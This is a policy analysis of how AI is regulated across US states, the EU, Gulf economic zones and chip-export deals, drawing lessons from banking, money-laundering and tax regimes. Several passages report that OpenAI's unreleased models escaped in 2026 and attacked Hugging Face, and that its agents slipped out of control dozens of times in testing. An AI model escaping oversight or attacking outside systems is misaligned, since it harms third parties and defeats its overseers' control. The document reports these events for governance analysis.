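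Under Europe's medical device rules, a certifier recognized across the continent failed to catch a serious fraud. The French company PIP chose and paid a German body, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its quality system, and for years PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The certifier mostly reviewed documents and announced its visits in advance. French inspectors found the fraud in 2010, after doctors had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. An AI certifier that relied on a developer's own test reports could miss a problem in the same way, and AI models have no physical failures like ruptures to alert outsiders.

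### How Delaware got safety conditions from OpenAI

Delaware's strongest influence on AI safety so far has come from its nonprofit law. OpenAI registered there as a nonprofit in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means everyone.

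In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its commercial business from the nonprofit's control. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wrote to its lawyers that October. She could in theory have challenged the plan, with billions of dollars of investment depending on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). OpenAI changed course after pressure from her and from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit instead. On 28 October 2025 Jennings announced that she wouldn't object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained in return. The main ones are:

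- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require fixes or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
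- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Ordinary company law could not have produced this list, because it has no official charged with representing outsiders. OpenAI also couldn't escape by moving to Texas, as Tesla did, because a charity's assets must keep serving its purpose and the attorney general can go to court to protect them. California had similar power over OpenAI because the company operates there, and the state won a commitment that it would stay, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

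### What has come of the conditions

OpenAI has met the easiest condition to check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. His appointment gave the nonprofit two directors, out of 11, who don't also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site by critics of the company, accepts that this meets the minimum but argues that the other nine still answer to investors as well as to the mission. It also says that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission statement and closed several safety teams. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that people should judge developers by results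 that outsiders can verify.

Such judgements are difficult because none of the published commitments requires the committee to disclose what it reviews, what it orders or how often management resists. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) at the time of the deal that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

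The hardest test was the escape of OpenAI's experimental models in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The power to halt a release didn't help, because OpenAI hadn't released these models. The committee's authority to review how OpenAI develops models covered such testing, but the attack happened anyway. In October three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Their letter gives only one side of the dispute, but if they are right, the committee may hear less from the staff who see problems first.

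Delaware has since subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). California went further and sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and obstructed the state's investigation. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which also apply to ordinary companies. California, where OpenAI operates, could therefore sue without any special authority over the company's legal form.

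A zone could copy Delaware's method. ADGM and DIFC both let founders create foundations, and a developer might give one control of its company. For the zone to have Jennings's influence, its law would need to give an independent official the duty to protect the foundation's intended beneficiaries, including people abroad, and the power to go to court for them. A developer that wanted to reassure customers might accept this. But OpenAI chose its legal form in 2015, when it was a small research charity. Having seen what followed, a new developer would probably hesitate to choose the same one.

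## Do large markets and chip suppliers force zones to raise their standards?

Large markets have changed what AI firms sell, but rarely the rules of the zones that host those firms. The United States has more influence over the Gulf because it controls the supply of the most advanced chips. It has used that influence mainly to keep chips away from China and to attract investment, and its public terms include almost nothing about the safety of AI models.

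### How California changed other states' cars

In 1970 Congress let only California set car emission limits stricter than the national ones. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to California's level, allowed California to go further again, and let other states choose between the two sets. In 1994 twelve eastern states asked to use California's newer limits. *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2022) takes this history from David Vogel's work and distinguishes two kinds of California effect.

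In a *de jure* effect, other governments copy the strict rule, as the eastern states did. In a *de facto* effect, firms follow the rule even where no government requires it. Josephson's example is a 1986 California law that requires warnings on products containing chemicals known to cause cancer or birth defects. Labelling every item can cost less than working out which will be sold there, so shoppers in other states see the warnings too.

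If some firms follow a strict foreign market's rules but the zone doesn't adopt them, firms that don't sell in that market can still use the zone's laxer rules.

California's influence over cars also depended on federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling it for the state's newest rules, which would have ended most sales of new petrol cars by 2035. California sued. State AI laws face a similar federal threat.

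### Bradford's five conditions and a firm in Abu Dhabi

In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford set out five conditions for the effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, regulatory targets that can't move away, and products that firms can't easily tailor to each market. A company registered in ADGM could run a chatbot on servers in Abu Dhabi and sell it in Germany.

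A large market's influence on a company depends on where else the company can sell. An AI company based in Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) has to sell outside that small zone, and giving up the EU's 450 million people would be expensive. But a firm that writes Arabic software for Gulf ministries could ignore EU rules without losing sales.

The large market's regulators need the expertise to write workable rules and the means to find and punish breaches. The EU's enforcement capacity is uneven. The Commission can now act against developers of general-purpose models, but national authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

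Politicians in the large market also have to keep wanting strict rules. Bradford links this preference to wealth and to public alarm after accidents, and both can change faster than a market's size.

A strict rule spreads only if its target can't move away. A producer can ship hazardous waste to a country with weak rules, and a shipowner can register a vessel in Liberia or Panama. An AI firm can move its registration and training runs almost as easily. Josephson found in 2022 that Google and Meta listed no data centres in California, although both were headquartered there, so a law on models built in the state would have been easy to avoid. The company in ADGM can't move its German customers, so a rule that covers sales to them is harder to avoid.

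Finally, it must be costly to make one version for the strict market and another for everybody else. Sometimes the law makes separate versions impossible. For example, two companies can't merge in America and remain separate in Europe. For AI, the cost depends on how early in development the versions have to diverge (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*). A rule on training data may force a developer to train a second model from scratch, while a rule on labels may require only a short message for users in Europe.

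So the company in ADGM will probably obey European law in Germany. Whether its customers in Nigeria benefit depends on the rule.

### How the AI Act reaches firms abroad

The EU's AI Act covers firms that sell in Europe and foreign firms whose systems produce output that people in the EU use. It applies to a recruitment company in Dubai that uses AI to rank applicants for an employer in Berlin, even if the company has no office in Europe. Foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

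The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office now expects developers to have appointed a representative, prepared their documents, and either signed its code of practice or found another way to comply.

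The Commission's tone hardened in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, when a spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

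These powers are weak in part because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission also can't send inspectors into a data centre in Abu Dhabi unless the host agrees. Its strongest sanction against a firm there is to bar it from the European market.

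### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the first draft of the AI Act, asking whether a multinational firm would stay in Europe and, if so, whether it would sell its European version elsewhere. They expected a de facto effect, with firms selling the European version elsewhere, for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices, software that manages workers and some legal technology. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and for most prohibitions, because firms would withdraw banned products from Europe. They expected labels to spread only weakly, since firms could easily switch them off outside Europe.

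The expected cost of compliance was modest. The Commission estimated that the draft would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

The main forecast is still untested because the high-risk rules haven't started. The forecast about labels looks slightly too cautious. More than 180 organisations have signed the Commission's code on marking AI-generated content, according to 高, and OpenAI, one of the signatories, has extended its hidden marks to audio. Connecticut, Washington and Utah now also require developers to embed such marks. As more places require them, a firm saves less by switching them off elsewhere.

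Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which firms build other products, might follow European rules everywhere. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that cover a model wherever they sell it. But Anthropic and OpenAI first did so in 2023, before the AI Act was final, so the law may have mainly reinforced an existing practice.

Josephson estimated about an 80% chance that a California rule on models trained on Californians' personal data would change products elsewhere. Nobody can reliably find and remove Californians' data from a dataset scraped from the whole internet, and training a second model is expensive. Josephson also gave about 80% if California passed a risk-based law like the EU's, but only about 20% for a rule triggered by the amount of computing power used in training, partly because a developer could sell California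 an earlier, less-trained snapshot of the same model.

California hasn't passed the kind of training-data rule that Josephson described, but Meta's experience in Europe suggests that the 80% figure was too high for firms that know where their users live. In June 2024, after the Irish regulator intervened, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts but kept using Americans' posts. When it resumed the plan in May 2025, it let Europeans object, a right it didn't offer most Americans. Josephson's argument still holds for text scraped from the open web, which seldom shows where its author lives.

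The compute forecast failed for a different reason. In about an hour of searching, Josephson found nobody seriously discussing rules based on model size, and concluded from this that the public didn't want them. Within four years, California, the EU and South Korea all had laws with compute thresholds. Developers don't seem to have kept their models small to avoid these laws, probably because customers pay for the strongest model. It is unclear how much the thresholds have changed behaviour outside the places that set them.

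### Three state laws on frontier AI

The best evidence of rising standards comes from American states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

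New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It also requires firms to publish frameworks, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and makes a first violation cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a first among the states.

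Each state therefore copied the one before and added something stricter, the reverse of a race to the bottom. But the laws share a weakness. According to the Associated Press report *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026), developers write their own frameworks, and the auditor in Illinois reviews whether they follow their own policies. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass.

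Opponents of these laws also expect them to spread, and object for that reason. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that California and New York shouldn't be "dictating AI policy for the entire nation". In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he counted almost 50 AI bills pending in California and more than 130 in New York, and asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute predicts in Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* that any comprehensive California law would probably become the national standard, because many AI companies are based there and its market is large.

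Rinehart's two reasons for California's influence have different implications for zones. If the influence comes from California's market, it also reaches a developer in Abu Dhabi that sells to Californians. If it comes from companies having their headquarters in the state, it may have little effect on a developer that has never been there. The states that copied California have large markets of their own and are not competing to host developers from a small base. None of the zones in the Gulf or Asia has adopted an equivalent law, although South Korea has a national one.

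Other state rules have weakened. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems resembled the EU's high-risk rules. In May 2026, under pressure from the governor, legislators replaced much of it with a requirement to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them.

### Delays and withheld products in Europe

The EU has postponed the part of the AI Act that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread abroad. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, will start in August 2028, a year later than planned. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, along with a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined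 EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval later that month.

One cause was that the official technical standards were late. Firms that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's researchers. Competition mattered too, since supporters presented the changes as a way to protect European companies. But the EU didn't delay the duties of general-purpose developers, and the new ban made the law stricter. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only bought itself time. If she is right, most of the strict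 rules will still apply, but later than planned.

Firms have also kept products out of Europe:

- Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after the Irish data protection regulator raised questions.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its main AI features, blaming the Digital Markets Act, and released them in the EU the following spring.
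- Meta said in July 2024 that it wouldn't release its models that handle both images and text in the EU, because the rules were too unpredictable. The licence for its Llama 4 models, from 2025, denied companies based in the EU the right to use them.
- OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU and Britain, and added them about three months later.

Most of these delays lasted months, and the firms mostly blamed privacy and competition law. The delays are still evidence against a strong Brussels effect, because the firms could treat Europe separately while offering the unchanged product elsewhere. It is hard to know how common such separate treatment is now. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

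### The American order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", told the Commerce Department to list problematic ones, and threatened to withhold money for broadband and other programmes. The White House said it wouldn't target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) called California the hardest hit, because it had passed more AI rules than any other state since 2016.

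The order had little visible effect in its first six months. Levy found no sign by June 2026 that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under it, and states had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Its influence was most visible in states run by the president's party. In Utah, a bill modelled on the California and New York laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo opposing it. Florida's House speaker cited the president's position when his chamber refused to advance a bill on chatbots. Colorado's law did lead to a court fight, according to *Who gets to regulate AI*, an unsigned October 2026 explainer from Addicting Info.

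Congress is the larger threat to state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

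Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible. For zones, the choice between the two drafts matters more than whether any one state law survives. Removing state rules without replacing them would leave the EU as the only very large democratic market with strict rules on frontier models. A federal power to block models would let Washington shut a developer out of the world's most valuable market, wherever the developer was based.

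### What Washington asks for its chips

A zone that hosts data centres depends on chip suppliers as well as customers. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced AI chips, and since 2023 exporters have needed an American licence to send them to the Gulf.

In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Licences came more slowly. Microsoft said it received approval in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, G42's full allotment of chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned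 5-gigawatt campus. Abu Dhabi will need many more approvals to fill the campus, so Washington's influence should last for years.

American law keeps the text of export licences confidential, but the two governments and the companies have described the main demands:

- *Security.* G42 and HUMAIN have to meet strict security and reporting requirements. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology.
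- *Ownership and suppliers.* Under American pressure, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.
- *Users.* The governments reserved the computing power of the Abu Dhabi campus for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which have to check who their customers are.
- *Investment.* The UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home.

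These demands have changed what hosts do, as American pressure did in Malaysia. But the published terms don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, limit what a developer may train, or report a model that escapes its controls. Customer checks might stop a known criminal or a sanctioned company from renting chips, and good security makes models harder to steal. Both help with safety, although Washington's main purpose was to keep the chips from China.

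The United States came closer to regulating models in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights (the files that contain a trained model) of the most capable unpublished models, and would have set security standards for foreign data centres that stored them. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before firms had to comply. Fortune reported in June 2026 that the United States had restricted exports of Anthropic's top models because of research into them.

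Washington could add safety conditions to its chip licences more easily than Brussels could impose them, because a developer needs chips even if it never sells anything. But Washington has weaker reasons to act. A chatbot in Abu Dhabi that gives dangerous advice to people in India is mostly not an American problem, unlike a chip that ends up with the Chinese army. The administration would also be demanding safety measures abroad that no federal law requires at home. And if its conditions became too strict, Gulf buyers might turn to Chinese chips, though these are less powerful and harder to get in large numbers.

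### Which rules travel with a product

The table applies Bradford's last two conditions, targets that can't move and products that firms can't split, to the main kinds of AI rule.

| Rule in the large market | Can a firm in a zone treat other customers differently? | Does the rule travel? |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content | Yes, cheaply | Weakly, until many markets require it |
| Block dangerous or illegal answers | Yes, with a different filter for each country | Weakly |
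| Limit the training data | Only by sorting people by country or training a second model | Often, for data from the open web |
| Test a model before selling it | Hardly, since one test covers the same model everywhere | Yes, though the firm may fix problems only for the strict market |
| Protect a model from theft | Not if all customers use the same model | Yes, if a regulator can check |
| Publish a safety framework | No, since anyone can read it | Yes, as information |
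| Control the internal use of a model that is never sold | The model has no customers | No, unless the firm sells something else there |

Internal use is the largest gap, and it matters more as developers keep their strongest models for their own work. The AI Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on sale. Its preamble also suggests that the rules don't apply to a model used only for a developer's internal processes if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights in the EU. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and to send summaries to the state.

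After OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to 高. The Commission could still press OpenAI for answers because OpenAI sells other models to Europeans and has a lot to lose in Europe.

A zone laboratory that sold nothing in Europe or America would face no such pressure. A government might fund one for its own use, or an investment firm might train a model only for its own trading. Regulators in the large markets couldn't threaten to block such a laboratory's sales, so it would be up to the host and the country that licensed the chips to control it.

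## What has stopped races to the bottom before, and would it work for AI?

International agreements have slowed some races to the bottom, mostly where outsiders could detect and penalize governments that broke their promises. Governments have used four main tools: common minimum standards, public lists of countries with weak controls, minimum tax rates, and agreements to accept each other's rules. AI regulators could use any of these, but breaches would be harder to detect, and the tools work poorly when the United States or China stays out.

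### Minimum capital for banks

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the 1980s American banks complained that Japanese rivals could lend more cheaply because Japan let them hold less capital. No government wanted to raise its requirement alone, just as the zones in the two-zone example would tighten together but not separately.

American and British regulators broke the deadlock in January 1987 by agreeing on a common capital standard and hinting that they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. The next year the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, adopted a similar one. Banks had to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. A $100 million loan to a company needed $8 million of capital, the same amount in home mortgages needed $4 million, and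 lending to a rich country's government needed none. Among large banks in the main member countries, the average ratio rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996.

Banks soon found ways round the capital rules. They needed no capital for a promise to lend for less than a year, so they offered promises lasting 364 days. Under American rules from 2001, they needed only $1.6 million of capital per $100 million of top-rated securities made from mortgages, less than half as much as for the mortgages themselves. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found that banks had moved $1.3 trillion of assets into separate vehicles while guaranteeing the vehicles' debts. The banks bore most of the vehicles' losses in the 2007 crisis and had set aside little capital for them.

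The second Basel accord, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. When the Basel Committee later asked banks to assess identical portfolios, the results differed so much that a bank reporting a 10% capital ratio might have reported 8% or 12% with another bank's model. In 2017 the committee limited how far a bank's model could reduce its capital requirement. The American state laws on frontier AI have a similar weakness, because auditors check developers against safety frameworks that the developers wrote themselves.

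Bank supervisors can see many breaches of the Basel Committee's capital rules, but the committee can't punish violators. In 2014 it rated the EU's version of the rules "materially non-compliant", and no penalty followed. Countries with large markets can impose a stronger sanction by denying access. Since 1991, American regulators have been able to keep out a foreign bank if no supervisor in its home country oversees the whole group.

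The United States and China both belong to the Basel Committee, but its standard weakens when a large member hesitates to adopt it. In January 2025 Britain postponed its last package of Basel rules to 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the largest rich economies set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering. Its assessors visit countries and judge their laws and their enforcement. A country with serious gaps that agrees to fix them goes on the "grey list". FATF can't fine anyone, but foreign banks check payments from listed countries more carefully, which makes business there slower and more expensive.

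In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The estimate may include the effects of other economic problems, since countries with weak controls often have weak economies too.

The UAE joined the list on 4 March 2022, according to National Law Review's *The UAE Exits FATF’s Grey List* (2024). Malta, Panama and the Cayman Islands were on the same list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2024) describes what the UAE did to get off it:

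- asked foreign governments for more help with investigations;
- supervised businesses outside finance, such as estate agents, more closely and punished more breaches;
- did more to stop criminals from hiding behind companies;
- gave its financial intelligence unit more resources;
- investigated and prosecuted more money laundering;
- punished firms that failed to apply international sanctions.

Most of the steps the FATF required of the UAE concerned enforcement, so a new statute would not have been enough. The FATF removed the UAE from its grey list in February 2024, after an on-site visit (FATF, 2024).

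The UAE kept tightening its rules after that. A law in force since October 2025 raised the maximum fine for companies to AED 100 million (about $27 million) or the value of the criminal property, whichever is greater, and made financing the spread of weapons a separate crime, according to Hadef & Partners. The firm expected another FATF evaluation in 2026, which gave the government a reason not to relax the rules.

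The listing's economic cost to the UAE is hard to see. Foreign direct investment there rose from $22.7 billion in 2022 to $30.7 billion in 2023, even though the country was on the list throughout 2023. Investors may have cared more about its other attractions, or the government may have acted quickly because it feared losses that hadn't yet come. Some restrictions also continued after FATF removed the UAE, which Reuters (2024) reported was still on the EU's own list of high-risk countries at the time. The EU took it off only in 2025.

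For zones, the most useful feature of the list is that it names whole countries. DIFC and ADGM have their own financial regulators, but both suffered from the UAE's listing, so the federal government had a reason to deal with weak supervision anywhere in the country.

FATF is much less willing to list powerful states. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), FATF's June list, includes 22 places, among them Kuwait, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands, but no permanent member of the UN Security Council, not even Russia, whose membership FATF suspended in 2023. FATF criticised the United States in 2016 for knowing too little about who owned American companies. In 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring domestic companies to report their owners, and the country stayed off the list. Large economies can still be listed, as Turkey and South Africa both have been.

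### A 15% floor under corporate tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. The minimum applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, so it doesn't cover most of the start-ups on Dubai's AI campus.

If a large company earns $100 million in a zone that charges no tax, the host country can collect a top-up of $15 million. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. The company pays the $15 million anyway, so the host only gives away revenue by leaving the rate at zero, and no country has to persuade the others to punish it.

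Singapore, the UAE, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar all introduced top-up taxes in 2025. All six had used low taxes to attract companies, so this is the clearest case of a common tax floor changing what competing hosts do.

Hosts can still compete under the global minimum tax, because a company can exclude some profit from the top-up tax in proportion to its payroll and physical assets. From 2033 the exclusion will be 5% of each, so a data centre with equipment worth $1 billion could shelter $50 million of profit a year. The minimum tax therefore affects a company with only a registered office in the zone more than one that runs a data centre there.

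The other way is to pay companies credits. Suppose a company earns $100 million, owes $15 million in tax and receives a $10 million credit. If the credit only reduces its tax bill, its rate falls to 5% and the top-up takes back the $10 million. If the government pays the credit in cash, the rules count it as income. The rate is then 15/110, or 13.6%, the top-up is $1.5 million, and the company keeps $8.5 million of the credit. Singapore already offers credits of this kind, and Hadef & Partners reports that the UAE has considered one worth 30–50% of some research spending.

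The United States also won an exception. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States, and Congress considered higher taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American firms. Congress dropped the proposal after the other G7 governments promised an exemption, which the wider group of countries approved in January 2026. Foreign governments can no longer collect the missing tax from American groups on their profits in third countries, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits.

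American firms still pay the host country's own top-up tax, so a company like Amazon owes it in Dubai as long as the UAE keeps it. If the UAE repealed it, only the United States could collect the difference. The American minimum is slightly lower and applies to a group's total foreign profits, so high taxes in Germany could offset a zero rate in a zone. Most leading AI firms are American, so the exemption weakens the minimum tax for the firms that AI zones most want.

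### When one place accepts another's rules

Mutual recognition rewards places with strict standards. If Germany accepts certificates from Dubai, a firm certified in Dubai can skip a second test in Germany, which gives Dubai a reason to keep its standards acceptable to Germany.

The EU's rules on transferring personal data show what a small jurisdiction has to prove. Companies can send data freely to a place whose protection the European Commission judges essentially equivalent to Europe's. The Commission looks at the law, the independence and powers of the regulator, whether foreigners can go to court, and how easily the government can read the data. It must review each decision at least every four years. Jersey and Guernsey have passed, so small places can qualify. But the EU's highest court cancelled two arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance.

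In aviation, countries can make their recognition of each other's rules depend on a common minimum standard. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US aviation regulator checks whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. If a country's regulator doesn't, the US can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the rules they were issued under meet the same standards. Both countries therefore use the same minimum standards, but each decides for itself whom to let in.

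Governments can fail to agree even on technical matters. They began trying to harmonise their rules for medical devices in 1992 and hadn't succeeded 20 years later, according to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). One main reason was that they couldn't coordinate the changes to their laws.

An AI zone would probably have to show that its rules cover the same dangers as the foreign law, that its regulator is independent and has refused or punished firms, that foreign inspectors can visit, and that the national government won't override the arrangement. DIFC would struggle to show such a record for its regulator, since it still had no certification requirements for high-risk AI more than two years after introducing its rule. Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign body can certify high-risk systems only if the EU has an agreement with its country, so the UAE would also have to negotiate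 one for DIFC.

Countries also lack a common standard to recognise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all of the 20 places it studied cover the same four functions in similar terms but differ in almost everything else. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they cover by both a property of the model and a numerical threshold. Singapore defines them by the kind of output they produce.

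### Would anybody see an AI firm's breach?

The four tools depend on evidence that AI regulators mostly don't have yet.

| Tool | What reveals a breach now | What an AI version would have to check | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Bank accounts and supervisors' reports | Security, tests and internal use of models | A large market keeps the firm out |
| Public list | Visits and counts of prosecutions | Whether AI regulators inspect and punish firms | Customers and investors become wary |
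| Tax floor | Tax returns | Computing power used and tests carried out | Another country would have to do the missing test |
| Mutual recognition | The host's laws and record | The same, plus inspections of developers | Foreign regulators withdraw recognition |

The tax floor is the hardest to copy for AI. It works because France can tax a company that Dubai doesn't. But if Dubai doesn't make a developer test its model, France needs access to the model to test it, and may get that access too late to stop a theft or an accident during training.

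A public list would be easier to start. Assessors could check how many staff an AI regulator has, how many developers it has inspected and whether it has ever stopped a release. A friendly regulator could still inspect often and find nothing, but a zone with hundreds of AI firms and no inspections would be easy to spot.

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept a body that could give it a failing assessment. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, which would give China a large role in writing any common standard.

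### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues combine several of these tools. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators. Participating countries would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. The United States already attaches conditions to its chip exports, though mostly for other purposes.

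To earn a certificate, a country might have to license large training runs, the firms that carry them out and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre owners would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report large training runs. The suggested threshold for a training run is 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of California's, and would be adjusted over time to allow for more efficient algorithms and other changes.

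Countries would also have to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they could get a certificate. Usually each country hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a cheat. Here the punishment would be automatic, and countries would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the danger that one or two large markets could leave and set off further departures.

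The proposal fits zones quite well. The organisation would certify the UAE as a whole, so if one zone were lax, every AI firm in the country could lose its foreign customers. It could also monitor firms for small countries that asked for help. Similar monitoring might have helped the Bahamas, whose regulator was too small to supervise FTX.

A ban on selling AI models would be easier to enforce than a ban on importing products made with them. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. AI now writes a lot of the world's code, so a customs officer would have little chance of finding out which models helped write an accounting program.

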